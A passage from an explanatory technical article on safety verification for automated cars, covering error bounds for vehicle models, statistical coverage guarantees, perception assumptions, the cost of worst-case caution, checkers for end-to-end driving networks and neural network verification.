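EDGAR's bounds still missed about one new measurement in 90. When Lützow and Althoff also estimated the car's dimensions and steering ratio from the data, only 93.6% of the new measurements lay inside the bounds. They had to triple the uncertainty to contain all of them. They attribute this to outliers in the data and suggest removing them. Removing an outlier makes sense if it comes from a fault in the recording equipment. But if the car navigates by the same signal, the proof has to hold even when such outliers occur. FASCar2's satellite positioning also jumped during the test drives, and the car's bounds include those jumps.

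The FASCar2 bounds look much better but are based on five repetitions of one gentle manoeuvre. Schürmann and colleagues also simulated 480 drives at up to 25 m/s, using a detailed model with 29 variables. They gave the detailed model random steering errors of up to 0.2°, and the simple model needed errors of up to 0.5° to reproduce the result. The difference comes from the simplification, and it grew with speed and sideways acceleration. The real car already needed the 0.5° bound at 10 m/s, so it might well need a wider one at 25 m/s. The researchers tested the tubes only in a numerical example, not by driving the car along them.

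### What ten thousand clean runs show

More test drives help, but slowly. Suppose engineers fix the bounds in advance and the car stays inside them in 10,000 independent runs. At 95% confidence, this rules out only escape rates above about 3 in 10,000 runs. If each run lasts five seconds, that rate is about one escape every four and a half hours of driving. Most escapes would do no harm, because there would usually be nothing just outside the tube to hit, but the proof would not cover them.

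The figure gets worse if the engineers fit the bounds to the same runs. With *d* adjustable bounds and *n* runs, Lützow and colleagues show that the share of new runs inside the model is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For a single bound and 10,000 runs, this again gives 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. For six bounds, as many as the FASCar2 study used, it gives about 10 in 10,000. If there are no more runs than bounds, the formula gives no information at all, and FASCar2 made only five.

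Averaged over many such fits, the guaranteed share of recordings is 1 − d/(n + 1), where d is the number of adjustable bounds and n is the number of recordings used. EDGAR's model had 16 adjustable bounds and 84 recordings, so such a guarantee would cover only about 81% of recordings. The measured result was much better, but it counts single measurements, while the guarantee counts whole recordings, which fail if even one measurement lies outside.

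A popular alternative is to fit the bounds on some of the runs, then rescale them by conformal prediction using the rest. The final size of the bounds then depends on fewer runs, so it varies more. In 50 repetitions with 200 runs of the simulated drone, the models of Lützow and colleagues always covered at least 90% of new runs, while the models with rescaled bounds covered less than 90% in up to 12 repetitions.

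Both methods require independent runs under the same conditions in which the car will later drive, so segments of a single afternoon's recording do not count as separate runs. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that test mileage is less useful when most of it comes from the same quiet motorways. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold once operating conditions change.

### Grip, load and wear

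A car's grip changes with the weather. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, a swerve at 4.8 m/s² leaves 6.4 m/s² for braking. If a wet road reduces the total to 5 m/s², only 1.4 m/s² is left during the same swerve. If the layer still uses 8 m/s², a fallback plan that needs the full 6.4 m/s² of braking would pass every check, but the car would slide out of its tube as soon as it tried to follow the plan.

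A model can allow for variation in grip by treating friction as uncertain. Althoff and Dolan (2012), in *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models*, include an uncertain friction coefficient, sensor noise and an uncertain starting state. They add disturbances to a simple model so that it covers the behaviour of a detailed one. They then use a program to search for ways of steering the detailed model that take it outside the simple model's reachable area. If the search finds none, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the simple model covers the detailed one. The search also compares the simple model only with another model, not with a real car.

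Load and wear act less visibly. In the FASCar2 model, how sharply the car turns for a given steering angle depends on the characteristic velocity

v_ch = √( l² · c_f · c_r / ( m · (c_r · l_r − c_f · l_f) ) ),

where m is the car's mass, l is the distance between the axles, l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and c_f and c_r describe how stiffly the front and rear tyres resist sideways slip. The car turns at a rate of v·δ / ( l · (1 + (v/v_ch)²) ), where δ is the steering angle. Luggage changes the mass and the centre of gravity, while worn or soft tyres change the stiffness.

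Suppose luggage in the boot raises v_ch from 25 to 30 m/s. At 25 m/s, the car then turns 18% faster for the same steering angle. At a steering angle of two degrees, this is equivalent to a steering error of 0.36°, which uses up most of the half-degree bound before any other disturbance occurs. Bounds measured with an empty car on new tyres may therefore not hold once the car is loaded. Engineers can test the car fully loaded and on worn tyres and keep the widest bounds, or they can store separate bounds for different conditions, in which case the car must determine which conditions apply.

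### What the proof assumes about perception

The bounds discussed so far concern the ego vehicle. For everything else, the layer relies on perception. Of the assumptions Pek and Althoff list, the main one is that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they enter the field of view. Koschi and Althoff's method accounts for road users outside the field of view by adding imagined ones.

| Input | Assumption | Example of a dangerous error |
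|---|---|---|
| Objects | Every road user in the field of view is on the list | A cyclist in plain sight is missing |
| Types | Each road user has the right label | A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian gets a top speed of 2 m/s instead of 12 |
| Positions and speeds | The errors stay within the stated bounds | A car is 4 m closer than reported, and the bound is 2 m |
| Map | Lanes and priorities are correct | The map has no lane where another car is about to merge |
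| Signs and lights | The car reads them correctly | The car misses a give-way sign |

The last two kinds of error can make both the plan and the prediction wrong. If the map omits the signs at an intersection, the ego vehicle's priority value rises from 2 to 3 and that of a car on the priority road falls from 5 to 3, so "right before left" seems to apply. The layer would then conclude that a car coming from the left has to yield, and would remove the crossing area from that car's predicted positions. But the car's driver can see the priority sign and has no reason to slow down.

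A missing object is worse, because no calculation refers to it. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 60 metres ahead are both driving at 14 m/s. A cyclist is riding in the same lane at 5 m/s, 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The detector finds the car but not the cyclist. The layer checks R_G1 for the car and finds a generous gap. The predicted area for the car does not overlap the plan, and the memory holds a valid fallback plan. At these speeds, the ego vehicle hits the cyclist after 2.8 seconds, even though every formula is true and every step of the proof is correct for the list of objects that the layer received.

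A short delay in detection might not matter. If the cyclist appears on the list after one second, the gap is still 16 metres. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs less than 8 metres of that to slow to the cyclist's speed. After two seconds, the gap is 7 metres and the ego vehicle can avoid a collision only by swerving. The layer can therefore tolerate missed detections in some camera frames, as long as there is a limit on how long a miss can last.

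Perception errors are much less dangerous when the perception system reports them. In the recorded drive that Pek and Althoff analysed, the layer would have intervened 101 times. About 18 of these interventions were justified by high uncertainty in the detected surroundings, and about 7 were unnecessary and caused by a vehicle that left the mapped area. In both cases the layer detected that its information was poor and enlarged the predicted areas, but the missed cyclist triggers no such response.

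### Bounding the errors of perception

Set-based state estimation replaces each measured position with a set that is certain to contain the true one. In every cycle, the estimator moves the old set forward using the motion model and keeps only the part that agrees with the new measurement. If the model puts a car between 40 and 44 metres ahead, and a sensor accurate to within 2 metres measures 43, the car must be between 41 and 44 metres ahead. Set-based prediction can use this set directly, without probabilities. However, the guarantee depends on the 2-metre bound being correct, and camera-based detectors have no such error bound.

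Conformal prediction instead estimates a bound from data and states how often it should hold. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies it to the outlines of obstacles, which the perception system describes as ellipsoids. For each case in a calibration set, a program finds the smallest factor by which the ellipsoid must grow to cover all the points that truly belong to the obstacle. On the road, the method enlarges the ellipsoids by a factor that is large enough for, say, 95% of the calibration cases.

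Enlarging the ellipsoids corrects for obstacles that the detector draws too small, but it doesn't help with a cyclist the detector misses, because there is no ellipsoid to enlarge. Developers could count a miss as an infinitely large error, but if the detector missed 1% of cyclists, those misses would be among the 5% of errors that the guarantee permits.

A single factor for all situations is also too cautious. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines reachability analysis with error bounds that vary with the vehicle's state, as perception errors do. Suppose a detector is accurate to 0.3 metres for objects 10 metres away but only to 3 metres at 80. If the 3-metre bound applied everywhere, the ego vehicle could never pass a parked car. Separate bounds let it pass, because the larger one applies only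 while the parked car is still far away. However, developers need enough calibration data for each range of states, and the data must still resemble what the car will meet.

Redundant sensing reduces missed objects because the layer can treat an object as real if either the camera or the radar reports it. If each sensor misses one object in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. But if heavy spray blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the joint miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The benefit depends almost entirely on how rarely the sensors fail together, which is hard to measure because such failures are rare. Accepting every object that either sensor reports also makes the car brake for more objects that do not exist.

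### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Some violations can be detected while the car is driving. If a set-based estimator predicts that another car is between 39 and 45 metres ahead and the sensor reading puts it between 48 and 52, the sets do not overlap, so at least one bound must be wrong. The ego vehicle can check its own model in the same way. A car that starts one of the two-second manoeuvres of Schürmann and colleagues more than 0.2 metres off its path is outside the set for which they computed the tube, and the layer can reject the tube at once.

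Such checks detect only what has already gone wrong, and loss of grip is the hardest to detect. A car braking gently at 1 m/s² may stay in its tube on a wet road just as it does on a dry one, so the check finds nothing until an emergency requires 8 m/s². The layer would have to assume less grip as soon as the wipers come on or the temperature approaches freezing, before any direct evidence that grip has fallen.

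A separate program can assess the whole scene when perception may have misunderstood it. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to label each scene as safe or unsafe. Conformal prediction turns the model's scores into a set of plausible labels, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set includes "unsafe".

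If only 2% of scenes are unsafe, a monitor that called every scene safe would be right 98% of the time, beating a 95% target without ever raising an alarm. The paper therefore calibrates each label separately, so that the target applies to unsafe scenes on their own. It also adapts the threshold to the scene, because an obstacle's size, colour and distance affect how hard it is to recognise. Even then, a 95% target allows the monitor to miss one unsafe scene in 20, and the target holds only for scenes like those in the calibration data.

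An alarm also does not give the missing cyclist's position. The layer verified the fallback plan in memory against the same incomplete object list, so the plan may lead straight into the cyclist. Slowing down immediately is usually better because it gives the sensors more time and makes any impact less severe, although the layer cannot prove that slowing down is safe.

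## Does worst-case checking make the car too cautious?

Engineers can make almost any assumption in a safety layer more reliable by widening it, for example by allowing for larger sensor errors, less grip or faster traffic. Each change also enlarges the areas the car must avoid, which may leave it with no acceptable plan in dense traffic.

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) describes a case where worst-case checking makes the car too cautious. The ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s in the left lane and wants to pass a vehicle moving at 1 m/s in the right lane. The slow vehicle might change lanes, so within a few seconds its predicted area covers both lanes and blocks every plan that passes it. The ego vehicle has to brake and stay behind a vehicle in the other lane. A human driver would pass, because the slow vehicle cannot block both lanes at once. Da also points out that a typical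 plan covers ten seconds or more, but the car drives only the first tenth of a second before replacing the plan. A proof about the end of the plan therefore concerns motion that will probably never happen.

Stopping carries risks too. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, warn that worst-case assumptions about hidden road users can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the car dangerously unpredictable. If the car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind hits it, that driver is usually at fault, so the crash does not violate the guarantee of legal safety.

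### The freezing robot

The best-known version of this problem comes from research on robots that move through crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010) observed in *Unfreezing the robot* that once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

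Trautman and Patel show in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that if people are walking towards the robot close together, there may be no gap even when the robot knows exactly where each of them will go. This is why Trautman and Krause rejected the explanation that the predictions are too vague, so that the areas where people might go fill the whole room. The mistake is to predict people's movements as if the robot were not there. Real pedestrians make room for one another, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance.

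In tests with real crowds, a planner that ignored this cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for one that modelled it. Trautman and Patel also warn against assuming that everybody will give way, which would make the robot aggressive.

If this diagnosis also holds for cars, more precise predictions will solve only part of the problem. Traffic has lanes and priority rules, and legal safety already relies on some cooperation, such as the duty of following drivers to keep their distance, but it does not rely on courtesy. A driver on the main road may slow down to let the ego vehicle merge, but a set-based prediction also includes the possibility that the driver accelerates, so the potential courtesy never helps a plan pass verification.

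### A left turn that depends on one number

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left, which takes 4 seconds. An oncoming car is 60 metres away, driving at the speed limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). If the layer assumes this car will not exceed the limit, the car can cover at most 55.6 metres during the turn, so the plan passes.

If the layer allows for speeding by 20%, Koschi and Althoff's default, and for acceleration of 5 m/s², the oncoming car can reach 16.7 m/s in 0.56 seconds, covering 8.5 metres. It can cover another 57.4 metres in the remaining 3.44 seconds, for a total of 65.9 metres, so the layer rejects the turn.

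| Assumed top speed of the oncoming car | Distance in 4 s | Turn with 60 m available |
|---|---|---|
| the limit | 55.6 m | allowed |
| 10% over the limit | 60.9 m | refused |
| 20% over the limit | 65.9 m | refused |

The middle row uses a value from *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018), which gives it as an example of the speeding a car should expect. The verdict changes at about 8% over the speed limit, or 54 km/h. The acceleration limit matters much less, since even at 1 m/s² a car that may speed by 20% covers 62.8 metres.

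With the 20% allowance, the ego vehicle has to reject every gap between 4.0 and 4.7 seconds that it could otherwise use. On a busy road, that could mean a long wait. But without the allowance, the layer would approve a turn in which a driver who sped up to 55 km/h could hit the ego vehicle.

### What the defenders reply

The layer rejects this turn only if it has to approve all 4 seconds at the start. Pek's layer can approve the beginning of a manoeuvre as long as the car has a fallback, which here is stopping before the oncoming lane. Suppose the ego vehicle can still stop there 2.2 seconds into the turn. If the oncoming car has kept its speed, it is then 29.4 metres away. Even with the 20% allowance, it can cover at most 29.2 metres in the remaining 1.8 seconds, so the layer can approve the rest of the turn.

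This works only if the ego vehicle can delay committing for long enough. If its last chance to stop comes after 1.5 seconds, the oncoming car is then 39.2 metres away and could cover 40.9 metres, so the ego vehicle has to wait. Short verified horizons have the same limitation. They keep the predicted areas small, but a plan can only be short if it ends somewhere the ego vehicle can safely stay, which rules out the middle of the oncoming lane.

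Orzechowski and colleagues also expect a car with good predictions to rarely use its fallback. They accept that putting safety first will make cars more conservative in the early years, but argue that it will also help the cars gain legal approval and users' trust sooner. Magdici and Althoff designed a car-following controller that phases in its safety manoeuvre, since most critical situations resolve quickly. They report that it guaranteed both safety and comfort in tests against real traffic data.

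The best evidence on traffic flow comes from *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow* (Althoff and Lösch, 2016). It examined a common worry that if an automated car leaves a large gap, other drivers may keep cutting into it, endangering the car's passengers. Althoff and Lösch used recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on an American boulevard and a motorway, left every movement unchanged, and calculated whether each gap would be safe if a human or a machine were driving.

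They assume that all vehicles can brake equally hard, so at equal speeds the safe distance is speed times reaction time. At 100 km/h, a human who takes 2 seconds to start braking fully has to keep a gap of 56 metres, while a machine that takes 0.3 seconds has to keep 8. The table shows how many gaps were shorter than the safe distance, leaving out gaps more than five times that distance.

| Situation | Reaction time 2 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
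|---|---|---|
| Following, boulevard | 51.63% | 3.26% |
| Following, motorway | 61.02% | 1.09% |
| Just after a cut-in, boulevard | 48.29% | 10.62% |
| Just after a cut-in, motorway | 78.60% | 14.12% |

An automated car could therefore follow about as closely as the people around it and still keep a safe distance nearly all the time. This is a good answer to the worry about large gaps, but it doesn't cover intersections. It may also be too optimistic for faster roads. Maierhofer and colleagues found that safe-distance violations were much more common in German motorway recordings. They assumed the same reaction time, but counted any vehicle that was too close for even a moment.

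Cut-ins remain a problem. Althoff and Lösch consider it unreasonable for the car to brake fully after a reckless cut-in just to restore the gap at once. A gentler response is easier on the passengers and the driver behind, but it leaves the car without a guarantee until the gap is large enough again.

Their data also support the critics on one point. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, more than half of the gaps that human drivers left were too short to stop in if the vehicle ahead braked fully. An automated car that often made emergency stops in such traffic would run a real risk of being hit from behind.

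### Keeping track of hidden areas

Some methods reduce caution by using information that a simple worst-case check ignores. Orzechowski and colleagues assume that a car could emerge from behind an obstacle at full speed, however long the ego vehicle has been watching. But a car driving steadily at 13 m/s would leave a hidden 20-metre stretch within 1.6 seconds. If nothing has appeared by then, any car still hidden there must have been driving slower or must have changed its speed.

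Wang, Burger and Stiller, in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, turn this into an algorithm. They divide the possible positions and speeds of a hidden car into small rectangles. At each step, the program moves the rectangles forward according to acceleration limits, then deletes those that cover road the ego vehicle can now see. In two simulated scenarios, almost no possible hidden cars remained after about 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The ego vehicle braked less than with the worst-case method and had the same guarantee.

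The method assumes that cars do not reverse and stay in the centre of their lane, and it does not yet cover pedestrians or cyclists. It brings no benefit at the corner of a wall, where new cars can enter the hidden stretch from the far end without being seen. Because the program keeps a record of what it has ruled out, if the sensors miss a car as it drives behind an obstacle, the program may keep treating the space there as empty.

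### Planning reactions

Da's solution is to plan a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. In the overtaking example, the ego vehicle passes on the left if the slow vehicle stays in its lane and on the right if it moves over. A strategy has to meet two conditions:

- Each trajectory avoids collisions in its own future.
- Two trajectories may differ only after the car has had time to notice which future is happening. If two futures look the same for 2 seconds and the sensors need 0.1 seconds, the trajectories must be identical for the first 2.1 seconds.

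Da proves that these conditions are enough. At every moment, the car follows a trajectory that fits everything it has observed, and up to that moment this trajectory is identical to the one for the future that actually happens. Da compares this approach in simulation with a planner that must find a single trajectory avoiding all the predicted areas.

| Scenario | Single trajectory | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
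| Passing the slow vehicle: success | 0% | 100% |
| Passing the slow vehicle: average speed | 5.02 m/s | 9.94 m/s |
| Crossing an intersection: ego vehicle went first | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Oncoming car turning left: ego vehicle went first | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Merging into dense traffic: collisions | 16% | 5% |
| Merging into dense traffic: merged before the fourth car | 30% | 88% |

These differences probably overstate how cautious a layer like Pek's would make the car, because the single-trajectory planner has no separate fallback. Pek's layer could let the car approach the slow vehicle with braking as its fallback. Once the car was too close to stop, a lane change in front of it would break the safe-distance rule, so the prediction would exclude it.

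A strategy requires working sensors, because the car needs new measurements to select which trajectory to follow, whereas a fail-safe trajectory stays valid without them. Da concedes this and recommends keeping a fallback for sensor failures. The planner also has to reduce the endless variety of possible behaviour to a few branches, and Da notes that there is little research on how to do this.

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) account for the ego vehicle's reactions by computing backwards from collisions. They find all the relative positions and speeds from which the ego vehicle could no longer escape if the other driver did the worst possible thing. The ego vehicle only has to stay out of this set, which is much smaller than the area the other car might reach.

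The computation took about 70 hours for a single other car, but the ego vehicle only has to look up the result while driving. Leung and colleagues tested two controllers on a full-size car at about 8 m/s, with a simulated car swerving into its path. One switched to the best escape manoeuvre when danger was near, which often meant heavy braking and sharp swerves. The other kept to the original plan as far as safety allowed, and was almost as safe and much gentler. Both still entered the forbidden set for a time, probably because the model did not quite match the real car.

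### Learning what other drivers do

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, shrink the predicted areas by learning how each driver behaves. Their program starts by assuming that a driver accelerates or brakes at no more than 0.2 m/s², and raises this limit whenever it measures harder acceleration or braking. They simulated 33 runs of a difficult cut-in taken from recorded motorway traffic.

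| Prediction of other cars | Runs with a collision | Average speed | Smallest distance | Strongest sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single path | 27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m | 3.21 m/s³ |
| Worst case, up to 3 m/s² | 0 | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m | 7.08 m/s³ |
| Learned limits | 0 | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m | 3.13 m/s³ |

In this scenario, worst-case prediction reduced the car's speed by 18%, made the ride rougher, and prevented no collision that the learned limits did not also prevent. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee under learned limits holds only while drivers stay within the limits learned so far. Over three seconds, a limit of 0.2 m/s² allows a car to be up to 0.9 metres from where it would be at constant speed, compared with 13.5 metres in the worst case. If a driver who has been steady suddenly brakes hard, the program can detect it only after the braking has begun.

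A planner could go further and predict how others will respond to the ego vehicle, as Trautman and Krause recommend for crowds. It could then merge into traffic that has no free gap, counting on the driver behind to slow down. But the proof would then depend on that driver choosing to make room, which the law does not require.

Planners can also use probabilities to ignore unlikely dangers. Rothenhäusler and colleagues train a network to estimate how likely each hidden spot is to contain a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. With these estimates, a planner could drive past most parked cars without slowing down. But if it ignored every spot with a 1% chance of hiding a pedestrian, about one in 100 of those spots would contain a pedestrian the plan had not accounted for.

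Designers can also keep the guarantee and accept rougher driving. Wang and colleagues describe a method for intersections where hidden cars are rare, in which the car brakes hard at one crossing in 100 rather than gently at all 100. The hard braking also affects the driver behind.

### What caution costs in tests and on the road

The most direct measurement of how strictness affects driving comes from *AutoAgent0* (2026), which used an informal checker that scores each plan and varied its threshold on 34 simulated routes. At the standard setting, there were two collisions, and the car ran out of time on two routes. The strictest setting eliminated the collisions, but 12 routes timed out and the success rate fell from 88% to 65%. The most lenient setting led to six collisions and four timeouts, so a moderate amount of checking helped the car to arrive as well as to avoid crashes. Similarly,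 in *SanDRA*, set-based prediction barely reduced the distance travelled in moderate traffic, while adding traffic rules reduced it substantially.

A car can also be overcautious without being safe, so slowing down everywhere is a poor substitute for checking the particular places where a collision is possible. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, without examining its internal workings. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins and was extremely hesitant before 66% of left turns across oncoming traffic. Yet it passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

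A stationary driverless car can block other traffic, including emergency vehicles. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator was pressing developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency services, according to *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026). *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymo robotaxis.

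Such stalls can have causes unrelated to formal checks. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that robotaxis ran out of power in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes other problems to unexpected situations that the cars have no script for.

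Some failures suggest too little caution. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed motorway lanes and of intersections where people direct traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had already banned them from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. To blame a stall on worst-case checking, an investigator would need a log showing that the planner proposed a good way forward and the check rejected it.

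## What can be proved when one network does perception and planning?

Such a log can exist only if the check is a separate step with its own inputs. Checking the safe-distance rule R_G1 requires the lanes and the speed of the vehicle ahead, checking the red-light rule requires the colour of the light, and a set-based prediction requires the position, speed and type of every road user nearby. An end-to-end network can turn camera images into a motion plan without expressing any of these as numbers. When the chipmaker NVIDIA announced its Halos safety system for automated cars in March 2025, its lead researcher on such cars, Marco Pavone, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". In a compositional proof, engineers verify each module separately and combine the results, so they need modules with defined outputs.

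A missing plan is easier to replace than a missing list of objects. If the network outputs only steering and throttle, a checker can use its vehicle model to simulate that command for a tenth of a second, followed by full braking, and check the resulting motion. A car that starts at 14 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² travels about 14 metres before it stops. Safety layers for reinforcement learning already check single actions in a similar way. The list of objects is harder to replace because no vehicle model can supply it.

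Some developers avoid the problem by limiting what the network does. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, report that in practice learned methods often choose only the manoeuvre, with a conventional planner underneath as a safeguard. Developers who want the network to do everything have to get the list from somewhere else, prove something about the network itself, or do without a proof.

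### A second perception system for the checker

A conventional perception system can run alongside the network and supply the checker with its input. The proof then has the same form and rests on the same assumptions as in a car with separate perception and planning modules.

NVIDIA offers carmakers an arrangement of this general kind. In January 2026, it described its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network for the core driving with a "parallel classical safety stack". NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* still describes independent safety checks alongside its driving model, Alpamayo. According to a June 2026 NVIDIA post, these checks are deterministic, rule-based functions that include perception, automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning.

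This broadly resembles Pek's safety layer, but emergency braking reacts to a danger that is already close. None of these descriptions mentions a proof that a plan avoids everything other road users may legally do. The underlying operating system meets ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, but that rating does not show that the driving decisions made on it are safe.

The rule for switching also differs. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed). Pek's layer intervenes whenever it lacks a proof, regardless of the planner's confidence. If the network itself produces the confidence estimate, that estimate is a poor guide, because the network can miss a cyclist and still report high confidence. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues,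 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robots, notes more generally that such internal signals describe the model and are only indirectly related to its performance.

There is little public evidence on how well these layers work. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November 2026, announces the system for Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. It is already on sale in China, where Mercedes-Benz's partner is Momenta rather than NVIDIA. The NVIDIA version is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended their partnership in October, and one aim is driverless services, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*, notes that the announcement includes no independent safety results.

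### When the network and the checker disagree

If there is a cyclist ahead, the network might not react to her, and she might not be on the checker's list.

| Network reacts | On the checker's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The plan can pass, and the proof covers the cyclist |
| no | yes | The checker rejects the plan, and the car uses its fallback |
| yes | no | The plan avoids the cyclist, but no proof covers this |
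| no | no | The checker can approve a plan that hits the cyclist |

The third case can be dangerous. If the network plans to swing out to pass the cyclist, the checker may reject the plan because an oncoming car could arrive during the pass. It then switches to a fallback that it computed assuming an empty lane. That fallback may brake too late to avoid the cyclist, whom the rejected plan would have avoided.

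The fourth case depends on how often the network and the checker's perception fail together. Suppose the network fails to react to one pedestrian in 10,000, and the checker's perception misses one in 1,000. If the failures were independent, they would coincide once in 10 million encounters. But the pedestrians the network misses are probably hard to detect, such as people in dark clothes at night. If the checker's perception misses a fifth of those, both fail once in 50,000 encounters, 200 times as often. Developers should therefore measure the checker's miss rate in the cases where the network fails. A million recorded encounters would contain about 100 such cases.

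Two driving stacks can fail together because of their sensors or their training data. NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, and the Mercedes-Benz system has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors. If both stacks use the same cameras, low sun affects both. If both learned from recordings with the same labels, both may fail to recognise a kind of vehicle that nobody labelled.

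### Letting the network supply the list

Where an end-to-end network also outputs objects, lanes and forecasts, a checker can use these without a second perception system.

In a common design, the first layers turn the images into a shared representation, and separate branches then produce the object list, the map and the plan. If only the planning branch makes an error, the list is still correct and the checker rejects the plan. But if the shared layers fail to separate a cyclist from the hedge behind her, the object branch does not list her and the planning branch does not avoid her. Checking the plan against the network's own object list therefore protects against bad decisions much better than against bad perception.

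For the collision proof, the list of objects only has to match the road within known error bounds. The planning branch does not have to use the listed objects. The bounds apply to a single version of the network. When developers train the network further, they change the shared layers, and the errors in the listed positions may grow even as the driving score improves, so they have to measure the bounds again for every release.

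Alpamayo also describes its reasoning step by step in words. This may help an investigator after a crash, but a sentence such as "slowing for the cyclist on the right" doesn't give the position or speed a checker would need to compute a reachable set.

### Proving properties of the network

Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself behaves correctly for every input in some range. The usual method, bound propagation, starts with the range of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, which values the neurons can take.

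Take a network that decides how hard to brake. Its input x runs from −1, when the gap ahead is ample, to 1, when it is far too short. It has two neurons and one output:

n₁ = max(0, x + 1), n₂ = max(0, x), y = n₁ − n₂.

The output y is 0 for no braking and 1 for full braking. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, then stays at 1. The engineers want to prove that y is never negative, because a negative value would make the car accelerate.

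The simplest method gives each neuron its own interval. Here n₁ lies between 0 and 2 and n₂ between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The proof fails even though the network satisfies the property. For y to equal −1, n₁ = 0 and n₂ = 1 would have to occur at the same x, but they occur at opposite ends of its range.

A better method keeps the bounds as functions of x. Since x + 1 is never negative in this range, n₁ is exactly x + 1. The other neuron, n₂, never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the straight line between its values at the two ends. Therefore

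y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0,

which proves the property. In the other direction, n₂ is never less than x, so y is at most 1.

In larger networks, such straight-line bounds are often too loose. The program then splits the problem, here into x below 0 and x above 0. n₂ is zero throughout one half and equal to x throughout the other, so the bounds become exact. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Good tools only need to examine a small fraction of these.

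The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, won the field's annual contest in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. The table shows some of the 2026 sets. The last column gives the average time limit per problem, but the tools may not solve every problem.

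| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 2 min |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min |
| Aerospace vision network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 60 min |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min |
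| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 min |

Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters according to Trend Hunter's *Mercedes And Nvidia Launch Alpamayo Based AI Driving Suite*, about 70 times as many as the largest network in the contest. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) explains that NVIDIA intends it mainly as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions in the car. The gap may also shrink quickly, since the tool that came second in 2026 was new and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

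Proofs are already practical for small networks that receive positions and speeds instead of images. CORA, a tool from Althoff's group in Munich, can verify that a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a given period. The 2026 contest included problems on adaptive cruise control.

### All images that contain a pedestrian

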